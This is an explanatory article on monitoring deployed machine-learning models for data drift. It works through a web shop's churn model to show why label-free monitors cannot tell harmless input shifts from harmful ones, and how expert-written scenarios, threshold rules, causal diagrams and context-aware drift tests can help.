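# Expert knowledge and human oversight in monitoring and updating machine-learning models

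## Why can a monitor not tell a harmless change from a harmful one?

A machine-learning model is a program that takes its rules from past examples. A bank might train one on old loans to estimate which applicants will default, and a shop might train one on earlier customers to estimate which current customers will leave, which is called churn. Each example pairs inputs, such as a customer's age and recent page visits, with a label, which records the outcome, such as whether the customer left. A model in use on live cases is called a deployed model, and its accuracy depends on new cases arising in the same way as the old ones.

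A model can become less accurate after an event, meaning something in the world that changes how its data arise. When shoppers stockpiled during the COVID-19 pandemic, the accuracy of the model that the grocery service Instacart used to predict what shops had in stock fell from 93% to 61%, according to Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021). A marketing campaign, a price war or a new rule can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

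Organisations therefore run monitoring software, called a monitor, alongside the model. The monitor tracks inputs, predictions and results, and raises an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern. An alarm may lead to an adaptation, which is any change to the deployed model in response to new data or knowledge. Examples include retraining, which fits the model again on recent cases, and recalibration, which corrects only the model's probabilities.

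Telling a harmless change from a harmful one would be fairly simple if true outcomes were known at once. The time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome is called the label delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts it at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that refuses a loan will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Until the labels arrive, the monitor has only inputs and predictions.

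### Feature drift, concept drift and data corruption

P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs X is, and P(Y|X) describes how probable each outcome Y is for a case with those inputs.

Feature drift is a change in P(X), such as when the shop's customers become younger. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), such as when customers of the same age and habits leave more often than they used to. (Much of the literature calls a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift" or "covariate shift", and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift".) Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, illustrate feature drift with a weather model that learned from autumn data and now runs in winter. Their example of concept drift is a diagnostic model that meets a new strain of an illness, so that the same symptoms point to a different disease. The model has learned an approximation to P(Y|X), so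 concept drift can make it wrong, while feature drift may leave it as good as before.

Data corruption is a fault in the data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects records and turns them into model inputs. The fault changes the recorded inputs without any change in the world. For example, if the program that looks up customers' ages fails and fills the gaps with a default value, the age column shifts even though the customers are the same.

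Drift also follows different patterns over time. It can be sudden, as when a new regulation takes effect overnight, or gradual, as when tastes change over several years. It can also recur, as with holiday shopping, or be temporary, as with a rival's one-week sale. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, suggest bringing back an earlier version of the model for recurring drift, retraining fully after sudden drift, and using a simpler model while temporary drift lasts. But a one-week sale and a permanent loss of customers can look much the same on the first day.

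### What the usual tests compute

The most common input test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of one feature, such as the ages of last year's customers and this week's. For every age, it computes the share of each sample at or below that age, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If this gap is larger than chance would usually produce, the test flags a change. With 1,000 customers in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.06 only one time in twenty. Engineers also run the test on the model's predictions, which filters out changes in features that hardly affect the output.

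Error-rate detectors instead track the model's mistakes, so they need labels. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps a running error rate and records its lowest level. It issues a warning when the rate climbs about two standard deviations above that level and declares drift at three. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length automatically. It repeatedly compares the older part of the window with the newer part. When their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and signals a change. ADWIN has proven bounds on false alarms and missed changes in the average it tracks.

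Input tests therefore give prompt results but measure the wrong quantity, while error-rate detectors, which measure a better one, give results late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates both problems in a simulation on one mental-health classifier. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant change in any of the three most influential features while the model degraded. A second distance measure, computed on all 22 features, gave sporadic alerts from the very start, and these were unrelated to the size of the drift. A detector that fired when precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are correct) fell by more than 5% caught the degradation soon after it began, provided labels arrived instantly. With the label delays usual for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended.

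### One alarm, two campaigns

A small example shows what goes wrong. The situation comes from Leest and colleagues' 2024 paper; the numbers are invented for illustration.

A web shop's churn model correctly gives young customers a 10% chance of leaving and older customers 5%. Young customers make up 20% of the total, so the expected churn is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. Within a few weeks, the young share rises to 40%, and the model's average prediction rises to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%.

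Suppose the shop's student discount campaign caused the rise, and the new young customers behave like the ones it already had. They leave at 10%, so the true total is 7%, as the model predicted.

Now suppose a rival caused the change. The rival advertises the same kind of product to young people, many of whom open an account at the shop to compare prices and then buy from the rival. Young customers now leave at a rate of 30%, while older ones still leave at 5%, so the true overall rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. Based on the model, the shop expects 700 of its 10,000 customers to leave, but 1,500 do.

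The monitor gives the same readings, and so sends the same alarm, for a harmless change and for one that has more than doubled churn. In both cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap at the boundary between young and older customers is 0.20, far above the 0.06 that would already be suspicious. The share of customers with a 10% prediction has doubled, and the average prediction has risen from 6% to 7%.

In Leest and colleagues' version of this example, the shop's campaign shifts the age feature and the rival's campaign shifts recent page visits, so somebody who knows the business might guess the cause from which feature moved. The numbers above were chosen to remove that clue. Real events probably lie somewhere between the two versions. Because they do leave some traces, it is worthwhile to write down in advance what a given event should look like, in a description called a scenario.

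### Why a better test does not help

When the inputs have the same distribution in both campaigns, a monitor cannot use them to tell the campaigns apart, even if it combines all the features or uses a neural network in place of a textbook statistic.

Take any rule that turns inputs and predictions into an alarm. The model computes its predictions from the inputs, so the rule depends on the inputs alone, apart from any random numbers it uses. Let A and B be two situations with the same P(X). The rule then receives data from the same distribution in both, and its output has the same distribution too:

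P(alarm in A) = P(alarm in B).

If A is harmless and B is harmful, the false-alarm rate in A equals the detection rate in B. A threshold strict enough to catch 95% of such rival campaigns also raises an alarm for 95% of the shop's own, and loosening it lowers both rates. More customers do not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of P(X), which is the same in both situations.

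The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the correct labels for cats and dogs swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. No statistic computed from the pictures can reveal the change, yet a classifier that was perfectly accurate before the swap is now wrong about every picture.

Several papers prove versions of this result for particular purposes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even someone with complete knowledge of the old inputs and labels and of the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if further assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible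 labels instead of one. It constructs two worlds with identical inputs and shows that a label-free rule reliable in both must return needlessly long lists in one of them. The shop faces the same trade-off. If it treats every influx of young customers as caused by a rival, it is safe but pays for unnecessary win-back offers.

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general treatment, adding time, T, as a third variable beside X and Y. Feature drift means that X depends on T. Concept drift means that Y depends on T even after accounting for X. A test for feature drift can be universal, meaning that, given enough data, it raises correct alarms with high probability whatever the distributions are. No universal test exists for concept drift, even with labels. Roughly, this is because hardly any two customers are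 exactly alike when inputs are continuous, so comparing "the same" customers before and after a change always requires an assumption about who counts as similar.

Experiments agree with the argument. Solozobov injected pure concept drift into 1.37 million loans from the platform Lending Club, covering 11 years, by changing P(Y|X) but not the inputs. No label-free measure changed at all in any time window. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, pooled a model's uncertainty scores over 10,000 images and tested how well the pooled score ranks bad batches above good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.955 for photographs degraded by effects such as blur, and 0.500 for untouched photographs with changed labels. The lack of change in the first experiment and the 0.500 in the second were inevitable because the quantities measured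 do not involve the labels, so both results are mainly checks on the software.

Sanderink's stock-market figure is more informative because the drift occurred naturally. The model ranked up to 100 American shares by expected return. Its pooled uncertainty scores distinguished its bad days from its good ones barely better than chance (about 0.55).

Input tests are still useful. The argument covers situations with the same inputs, but many events change P(X) and P(Y|X) together, which is why engineers use feature drift as a warning sign. It can miss real changes, because outcomes can drift while the inputs stay the same. It can also raise false alarms, because with enough data almost any difference in the inputs becomes statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none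 of the results mattered in operation. False alarms like these lead to the alert fatigue that engineers complain about.

### Labels, assumptions and outside knowledge

The impossibility holds for someone who has only inputs and predictions. Anything that differs between the two campaigns can break the tie.

Labels could help distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one, and the shop would need only a few. Suppose it knows what became of 50 young customers and blames the rival if ten or more have left. It will be wrong after about 2% of its own campaigns and 4% of the rival's. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes a family of detectors that likewise request labels for only some cases, and warns that the rules for choosing those cases can fail when the data or the model changes.

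However, nobody can get a churn label early. An investigator can look into a suspicious payment today, but whether a customer will have left by next month is still undecided. Sometimes a partial outcome can be used instead. Sanderink gave a detector the returns of shares before the full forecasting period was over, and the score rose from about 0.55 to 0.796. This was a simulation on historical prices for a single group of shares, so the gain may be different elsewhere. The shop's equivalent might be the proportion of new customers who never place a second order.

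Even when labels show that a model is making more errors, the model may not need changing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful when it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. This is a sensible definition of harm, but a shift can meet it even if retraining would not reduce the loss. Suppose the shop uses its model only to predict whether a customer will leave, with a yes for any probability above 50%. The model predicts no for everybody, so its error rate is the churn rate. After the rival's campaign the error rate rises to 15%, DDM raises an alarm, and the shop retrains. The new model still predicts no for everybody, because even young customers have only a 30% chance of leaving. But if the shop uses the probabilities themselves to budget for win-back offers, retraining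 is useful because it provides the new 30% figure.

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error of a fixed model and the best available model can each change without the other changing. It also shows that feature drift alone can call for retraining if the model is simple. Linear regression fits one straight line to what may be a curve, so when the customers move to another part of the curve, the best line changes. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour models are flexible enough to avoid this. Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on the change itself, the model and how the model is used, and Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' claim that real concept drift always lowers performance is too strong.

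Error-rate detectors also raise many false alarms. In a 2023 paper by Hinder and colleagues, DDM combined with a nearest-neighbour model detected the concept drift in 96% of runs on electricity-market data, but it also averaged more than five alarms over seven stretches of data in which nothing had changed.

An assumption can take the place of labels. If P(Y|X) has stayed fixed, the inputs determine the churn rate. Young customers still leave at 10%, so the total must be 7%. Under a different assumption, called label shift, leavers and stayers each keep their old age mix, and only the proportion of leavers changes. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can be right under both assumptions. The two answers can also differ by a large amount. If the young share in the example had risen only from 20% to 22%, a fixed P(Y|X) would imply churn of 6.1%, while label shift would imply 20%.

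Data can occasionally refute such an assumption. In the example, one third of leavers and about 19% of stayers were young before the change. Under label shift, the young share could therefore never exceed one third, so a rise to 40% rules label shift out. But no inputs the shop could record would refute the assumption that P(Y|X) has stayed fixed, provided customers of each type had appeared before. The rival's campaign violates this assumption, so a tool that relies on it to estimate performance without labels will report 7% after either campaign.

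The remaining source of evidence is knowledge from outside the data. A shop's marketing department, for example, knows whether it launched a student discount on Monday. This fact is not one of the model's inputs, so the argument above does not apply to it, and it is available weeks before any label. It gives the shop a reason to choose one assumption over another, because a discount that draws in more customers of a familiar kind should not change how they behave, whereas a rival's offer can be expected to. This knowledge can still mislead if both campaigns run in the same week, since the shop may then attribute damage caused by the rival's offer, which it does not know about, to its own discount.

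### A broken pipeline as a third explanation

Both explanations so far depend on the recorded data being correct. Suppose instead that neither company ran a campaign, and that the program that joins customer accounts to their profiles fails for a quarter of the older customers and gives them a default age of 20. Older customers are 80% of the total, so 20% of all customers are wrongly recorded as young, and the recorded young share rises from 20% to 40%. The model again predicts 7% churn, but real churn is still 6%.

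| Cause | Recorded young share | Predicted churn | True churn | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own campaign | 40% | 7% | 7% | Leave the model alone |
| A rival's campaign | 40% | 7% | 15% | Retrain or recalibrate |
| A failed join in the pipeline | 40% | 7% | 6% | Repair the join |

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, describes the same three-way confusion. A single alarm about falling page visits could result from a campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's flash sale, or a silent change in a table's format combined with out-of-date values.

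A response that suits one cause can do harm under another. After the failed join, half of the customers recorded as young are young and leave at a rate of 10%, while the other half are older and leave at 5%. A model retrained on these records learns that young customers leave at 7.5%, so it will underestimate their departures once an engineer repairs the join. Leaving the model alone is right after the shop's own campaign, but after the rival's campaign it means 800 unexpected departures per 10,000 customers.

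The pipeline's own records are a better way to find this third cause than labels, since they can show directly which joins failed and when each table was last refreshed. Telling 7.5% from 10% with a 5% risk of error on either side takes around 1,400 labels, compared with 50 for the rival's campaign.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested the effect of assuming the wrong cause of a change in the data. They estimated the current performance of a music-streaming service's churn model without new labels, using two methods. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of customers has changed and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, in the form they tested, assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed and carries the old labels over to the altered records. They simulated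 a real decline in listening, a failed join that set half of the activity records to zero, and both at once. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| What really happened | Assume nothing changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
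| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method does well when its assumption is true. When the assumption is false or both changes occur together, each does worse than simply guessing that performance has stayed the same.

The researchers propose recording what the pipeline does, such as whether the join succeeded for each customer. They then reproduce the known faults on old labelled data and reweight that data to account for the change in customers. This method generally gave the lowest errors in tests, but the researchers had planted the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the monitor had identified them. The method also helped to rank repairs. In one week of a twelve-week trial, a profile join was failing for a substantial share of customers, but fixing it would have gained almost nothing. A wrong payment mapping did the most harm that week.

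In the trial's eighth week, the observed churn rate nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance fell sharply, even without the planted faults. The combined estimate missed the fall. Labels arrived after 37 days, so a team relying on them would have learned of it more than a month later. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. Pipeline records can reveal a failed join, but they don't show why customers have started to leave.

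## How can experts describe an event so that a monitor recognises it?

Someone in the company often knows why customers have started to leave, but that person rarely receives the alarm. Alarms go to an on-call engineer, who may look after many models that other teams built. The marketing department knows about the student discount, and a data engineer knows which tables will change next week. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting such knowledge before anyone needs it and storing it in a form that software can compare with incoming data. It is the published version of the paper by Leest and colleagues that contains the example of the two campaigns.

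### Collecting and writing down scenarios

The method starts with elicitation, a structured way of drawing out what people know. Machine-learning engineers ask colleagues in marketing, product development, business strategy and data engineering which events could make a particular model wrong. Leest and colleagues suggest doing this through interviews, focus groups and observing people at work. These techniques come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system has to do.

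The engineers also review past failures. Where labels for past data are available, they compare the dates when the model's performance fell with the dates when its inputs shifted, and look for troublesome events that recur. This can reveal events that nobody thought to mention in an interview, but only if they have happened before, so somebody has to foresee the first price war in a market.

An engineer then records each event as a scenario with a fixed set of fields. The table shows a possible scenario for the shop's student discount. The age estimate is an example from Leest and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

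| Field | What it holds | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version of the affected model | Churn model, version 4 |
| Description | The event in words | Student discount, advertised at universities |
| Bayesian model | Expected values of the affected features, with uncertainty | Mean customer age: location 18, spread 1 |
| Understanding | Severity, speed, duration and recurrence of any concept drift, and how likely the event is (low, moderate or high) | No concept drift; starts suddenly, lasts four weeks, returns every autumn; high |
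| Response (optional) | What to do when the event is recognised | Leave the model alone |

The third field is the one that software can use. The expert states a belief about a parameter θ, such as the mean age of customers during the campaign, in the form

θ = Dist(location, spread).

This is a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the expert believes before seeing the new data. Its location is the expert's best guess, and its spread is the expert's uncertainty about that guess. If the prior is a normal distribution with a location of 18 and a spread of 1, the expert is about 95% sure the mean age will lie between 16 and 20. Customers' ages can vary widely even if the expert is certain of the mean, because the spread describes only uncertainty about the mean.

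Experts who find a normal distribution awkward can instead give a range, such as 16 to 20, in which all values are equally likely, or state a change relative to the training data. They can also limit the description to one group, for example by describing only young customers' page visits during a rival's campaign.

These options help with an easy mistake. A marketer who knows that students are about 20 may enter 20 for a parameter that is meant to be the mean age of all customers. If existing customers average 35 and students make up a third of recent traffic, the mean will be 30, so the marketer's figure is ten years too low even though it is correct for students. Asking separately for the newcomers' age and their number would avoid this.

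### Comparing the scenarios with the data

The comparison begins when an ordinary test detects feature drift. The software takes a window of recent cases, D, and treats each scenario, M, as a hypothesis about what produced them. It first calculates how probable the data are under the scenario, a quantity called the marginal likelihood:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

Inside the integral, P(D | θ, M) is the probability of the data for one value of the parameter, such as a mean age of exactly 18. P(θ | M) is the weight the expert gave to that value. The integral is therefore the weighted average of the data's probability over every value the expert considered possible. With several parameters, it runs over all of them.

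The software then combines this with P(M), the expert's view of how likely the event was in the first place:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) × P(D | M).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the scenario after seeing the data, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all the scenarios gives probabilities that add up to one. The paper prints an equals sign and leaves out this division, but the omission does not change the ranking of the scenarios. By default, P(M) is the same for every scenario. Otherwise, it comes from the three-point scale in the scenario, converted to numbers that sum to one.

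The integral rarely has a simple solution. Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate it by drawing many random parameter values, but this takes a lot of computing. It is quicker to choose conjugate priors, such as a normal prior for the mean of normally distributed data, because the integral then has an exact formula. The software applies the formula to each feature separately and multiplies the results.

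Finally, the software compares each scenario with a reference model, built from the training data, that represents the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The result is a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Strictly, a Bayes factor leaves out the prior probability of each hypothesis, P(M), but Leest and colleagues describe a comparison of posteriors, which gives the same number only if the priors are equal.

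The on-call engineer sees a list of the scenarios, each with its Bayes factor and the experts' recommended response. Alternatively, the system can carry out the top-ranked scenario's response automatically once that scenario's Bayes factor passes a set threshold.

### How overconfidence penalises a correct scenario

To illustrate the effect of the spread, suppose the last 100 customers have a mean age of 21, with a standard deviation of 10. The expert correctly foresaw the student discount but expected a mean age of 18.

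A mean of 100 ages has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1. If the expert's spread is s, the scenario's distribution for the observed mean is normal, centred at 18 with standard deviation √(s² + 1). The marginal likelihood is the height of that curve at 21. The table's second column gives this likelihood for three spreads, and the third shows what the expert would have scored by guessing exactly 21.

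| Spread | Expert expected 18 | Expert expected 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

A small spread scores well only if the guess is good. For an expert whose guess is off by three years, a spread of about three gives nearly the best possible score, and even a very vague spread of 10 scores better than a spread of 1.

The difference matters when there is a competing scenario. Suppose a second expert described a rival's campaign with a mean age of 24 and a spread of 3. That guess is also three years out, and it scores 0.080. If the first expert also chose a spread of 3, the two scenarios tie. If the first expert chose a spread of 1, the posterior probabilities are 27% for the student discount, which is what happened, and 73% for the rival's campaign. The shop would then be inclined to retrain a model that is working.

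More data make this worse. With 10,000 customers and the same observed mean, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the overconfident expert's scenario scores about 17 times lower than the rival one instead of 2.7 times lower. The prior can offset a small deficit. If the experts rated the discount "high" and the rival's campaign "low", and "high" counts three times as much as "low", the discount regains a narrow lead (53% to 47%) with 100 customers but not with 10,000.

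Leest and colleagues examined the same relationship in a simulation, using a Bayes factor of 5 as the threshold for recognising a scenario. They varied how far the expert's estimate was from the true value and how uncertain the expert claimed to be. Accurate, confident estimates generally identified scenarios best, but estimates with larger errors could still work if the stated uncertainty was high. Most of this follows from the formula, so the simulation confirms that the calculation behaves as intended but does not show whether real experts can supply suitable numbers.

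The paper is a short proposal for a conference track on new ideas, and it involved no real experts, events or on-call engineers. Leest and colleagues planned workshops, focus groups, surveys and interviews to find out which knowledge experts can state in enough detail, whether the comparison identifies events accurately enough, and whether engineers find the method helpful and achieve better business results with it.

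None of the group's three later papers tests whether experts' scenarios identify real events. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports what practitioners said they record about their systems. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way of finding causes. The 2026 experiments by Leest and colleagues concerned pipeline faults.

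### Where the comparison can mislead

Expert Monitoring cannot distinguish two campaigns that produce the same inputs, because accurate scenarios for them contain the same estimate. The data are then equally probable under both scenarios, so the posterior equals the prior. If an expert rated the discount three times as likely as the rival's campaign, the probabilities will stay at 75% and 25% however many customers arrive. Comparing scenarios is informative only to the extent that events affect the inputs differently and the experts know how.

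The method can also choose only among the events on its list. Because the posteriors add up to one, some scenario always ranks first, even if nobody imagined the real cause. If a shop had listed only five kinds of marketing campaign before the COVID-19 pandemic, the method would have ranked one of them as the most probable explanation for stockpiling. Two listed events in the same week cause a similar problem unless somebody has written a scenario for the combination. This limit applies to any method that selects from known causes. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, diagnose shifts in robotics by running several martingales at once. In such tests, a martingale is a running score that should not tend to grow while a particular assumption holds, so sustained growth is evidence against that assumption. They report faster and more accurate diagnosis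 than earlier methods, in simulation and on live hardware. Their method would presumably still misidentify, or fail to identify, a cause for which no one had designed a test.

Comparing each scenario with the training data gives almost no protection against accepting a wrong scenario when the drift is large. Suppose the mean age in the training data was 35. Under the reference model, the mean of a sample of 100 should then fall within two or three years of 35, so an observed mean of 21 is practically impossible. A clearly wrong scenario would be a campaign for pensioners that should raise the mean age to 45, with a spread of 3. The observed mean is very improbable under this scenario too, but the wider spread makes it less improbable than under the reference model. The Bayes factor in favour of the pensioner campaign is therefore about 10²⁹, far above a threshold of 5, even though the customers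 became younger.

If both scenarios are listed, the student discount would rank far above the pensioner campaign, so the danger arises when the right scenario is missing. A catch-all scenario would help. If it treats every mean age between 18 and 70 as equally likely, it scores 0.019 for the observed mean, which is far higher than the pensioner campaign's score. The student discount, the correct scenario, scores only 1.5 times as high as the catch-all with a spread of 1, and 4.2 times as high with a spread of 3. Both ratios are below 5, so a single feature from 100 customers would justify a suggestion to the engineer but hardly an automatic response.

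Multiplying the features' likelihoods causes a further error, because the product is correct only if the features are independent within each scenario, and features in customer data rarely are. In the example, age alone favoured the rival's campaign over the overconfident expert's scenario by a factor of 2.7. If the model also has a feature that almost duplicates age, such as years since leaving school, the same evidence counts twice and the factor rises to 7.3. Leest and colleagues state that the shortcut assumes little correlation between features. A joint model of all the features would avoid the double counting, but the experts would then have to say how the features vary together, which is harder than guessing a mean.

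The Bayesian model describes only the inputs, P(X), so it can help identify an event but cannot show whether the event also changes P(Y|X) and so makes the churn model wrong. That information comes from what the expert wrote in the "understanding" field. Suppose the software identifies the student discount with near certainty, and the shop leaves its churn model alone because a marketer once wrote that discount customers behave like other young customers. If they in fact leave as soon as the discount ends, the shop will learn this only from the labels. The engineer should therefore treat a high Bayes factor as evidence about which event occurred, and ask separately how the expert knows its effect on churn. The software does not check for events that change P(Y|X) without changing any input, because it starts comparing events only after feature drift.

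### Threshold rules

A rule is much easier to write than a scenario. A typical rule, from the survey of 94 studies by Leest and colleagues, triggers an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. Engineers often set such limits by their own judgement and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes, so the next team has to start again.

Rules are good at detecting values that cannot be right. An age of 180, for example, is wrong whatever marketing campaign is running, and a rule can catch it without a probability distribution. In the 2025 focus groups of Leest and colleagues, one team knew that about 5% of its cases should be positive. It treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model, but the rule did not show which.

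In the shop's case, the discount, the rival's campaign and the failed join would each push the share of young customers above a 30% limit. A rule that ages must lie between 18 and 100 would miss the failed join, because the default age of 20 is valid. Combining rules narrows down the possible causes. One team in the focus groups reacted only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. This reduced false alarms, and a rise in missing values also suggests a problem in the pipeline.

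For pipeline faults, experts can go further and write instructions for reproducing the fault on old labelled data. In their 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues give templates for six common faults:

- a field goes missing;
- a join fails;
- a table is out of date;
- recent events arrive late;
- a mapping between codes and categories changes;
- a new version of a workflow calculates features differently.

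When four simulated faults were present at once, the average error in estimating the model's performance fell steadily as more of them were identified. This kind of description works because engineers know what a failed join does to a table and can reproduce it in last year's data. Nobody can reproduce the effect of a rival's campaign on last year's customers, so a scenario for it has to rest on judgement.

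### Causal diagrams

An expert who cannot foresee particular events may still know how quantities in the business affect one another. A causal diagram records this knowledge as variables joined by arrows. For example, an arrow from age to page visits means that age affects how much a customer browses. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given the variables that point to it. When page visits change, the software can check whether customers' ages changed or the mechanism did.

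Suppose young customers view 10 pages a week and older customers view 4. If 20% of customers are young, the average is 5.2 pages. If the young share rises to 40% and everyone browses as before, the average rises to 6.4, entirely because of the change in age mix. Now suppose the average instead rises to 8.4, because young customers are also comparing prices and view 15 pages. This rise of 3.2 pages has two sources, and the amount attributed to each depends on which is changed first. If the age mix is changed first, it accounts for 1.2 pages and behaviour for 2.0. If behaviour is changed first, the age mix accounts for 2.2 pages and behaviour for 1.0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the possible orders and attributes 1.7 pages to the age mix and 1.5 to behaviour.

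The second figure is useful to the shop because it shows that young customers are behaving differently, which the student discount should not have caused. The shop can learn this even if nobody predicted the rival's campaign. However, the figure does not identify the rival, and it concerns browsing rather than churn.

In the system-maps proposal, Leest and colleagues extend such diagrams from customers to the whole chain of software. An engineer who sees a shift in the final decisions first finds the subsystem where it began, such as the data pipeline or the model server. The engineer then opens a more detailed diagram of that subsystem and looks for a changed component, such as a table that was not refreshed. If no internal cause appears, a third diagram, of the outside world, may show one, such as a service outage that reduced customers' activity. Sometimes customer activity itself has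 changed but none of its known causes has. The proposal classes such a case as undetermined, rather than assigning it to the nearest scenario on a list, because an unrecorded event or an undetected fault remains possible.

The approach takes considerable work. It needs records that connect raw data, features, predictions and decisions, but according to the proposal, current tools mostly cover only the pipeline. Several teams must also keep the diagrams up to date. The paper presents a research agenda, and simulated and real trials are still to come.

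### Drift tests that allow for known context

Experts can also tell a monitor which changes to ignore. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe a model that processes images day and night. An ordinary test compares each night's images with training images from all hours, so it raises an alarm every night. Making the test less sensitive would stop the alarms but also hide real problems. They instead let the practitioner name a context variable, C, that may change freely, which in this example is the time of day. The test then checks whether the distribution of the data given C has changed. Night-time images containing only wolves and owls raise no alarm, but an owl among the daytime images counts as evidence of drift.

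Cobb and Van Looveren start from a standard measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar cases are to others from the same period with how similar they are to cases from the other period. They set aside some of the new cases, for example a quarter, and repeat the comparison for the context of each one, giving much weight only to old and new cases with a similar context. The test statistic is the average of these comparisons.

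They then need to know how large the statistic would be by chance. The usual method is to shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate the statistic each time. Plain shuffling would ignore that night images are more likely to be new, so they first train a classifier to estimate the probability that a case with a given context is new, then reassign the labels with that probability. The p-value is the share of reassignments that produce a larger statistic than the real one.

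In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary tests raise far too many false alarms, while the new test kept to its intended rate. The new test also detected real changes more often than the obvious remedy of selecting old cases whose contexts match the new ones, especially when the new contexts formed two separate clusters. In a trial on photographs in six broad classes, with the model's own predictions as the context, the new test was more sensitive than the ordinary one when one or two classes had changed, and about equally sensitive when three or more had.

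For the shop, the natural context is age. The test would then ignore a rise in the number of young customers but respond if young customers started to browse differently. This is close to ideal when the rival's campaign changes page visits, as in the original version of the example, because only the harmful event should raise an alarm. But if both campaigns produce identical inputs, the test raises no alarm after either, so the shop avoids a false alarm but also misses the harmful event. An expert who names a context assumes that changes in it are harmless, and the test cannot check this assumption.

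The context-aware test also needs old cases with a similar context. If the context is "a student discount is running" and the shop has never run one, the test has nothing to compare the new customers with. A scenario can describe such a first occurrence, but the expert then has to supply numbers that the test would take from the data.

This earlier work partly addresses concept drift, although Leest and colleagues write that it does not. Cobb and Van Looveren list a version that tests the labels given the features, which is a test for concept drift, but they note that labels are rarely available during deployment. The user must also choose how to measure similarity between customers, as with any test for concept drift.

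### How often people write event knowledge down

The 2025 survey by Leest and colleagues shows how researchers have used this kind of knowledge. It covers peer-reviewed studies from 2009 to 2024 and classifies each piece of outside information by the part of the system it concerns, the aspect it describes, and the form in which it was recorded. The classification is called C-SAR, for Contextual System–Aspect–Representation. For example, the rule that age must be below 100 concerns the age feature, describes a normal property of it, and takes the form of a logical statement.

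Of the 94 studies, 21 describe the expected properties of events. The survey groups most of them by form:

| Form | Studies | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability model | 11 | Recognising an event, explaining an alarm, or simulating events to tune a monitor |
| Written description | 6 | Documentation, and communication between experts and engineers |
| Logical rule | 3 | Marking the period or the group of cases in which a change is expected |

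Two studies appear in two rows, and three of the 21 fall outside these groups. Expert Monitoring appears twice because its scenarios contain both a description and a probability model. It is also one of only three studies that put a prior on an event's effects, which records how unsure the expert is. Across all kinds of outside information, logical rules are more common than probability models (38 studies against 15). Researchers evidently find it natural to describe valid data with rules and an event's possible effects with probabilities.

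The figure of 21 probably overstates how much attention events receive, because the survey selected studies that already used information from outside the model. It is also little guide to quality, because Leest and colleagues did not compare the forms with one another. They call for trials before anyone treats the classification as a guide to good practice. They add that most of the studies describe an event as a fixed state, with little about how it develops over time. Yet timing may be the most useful thing an expert could tell a shop that must decide whether a one-week sale justifies retraining.

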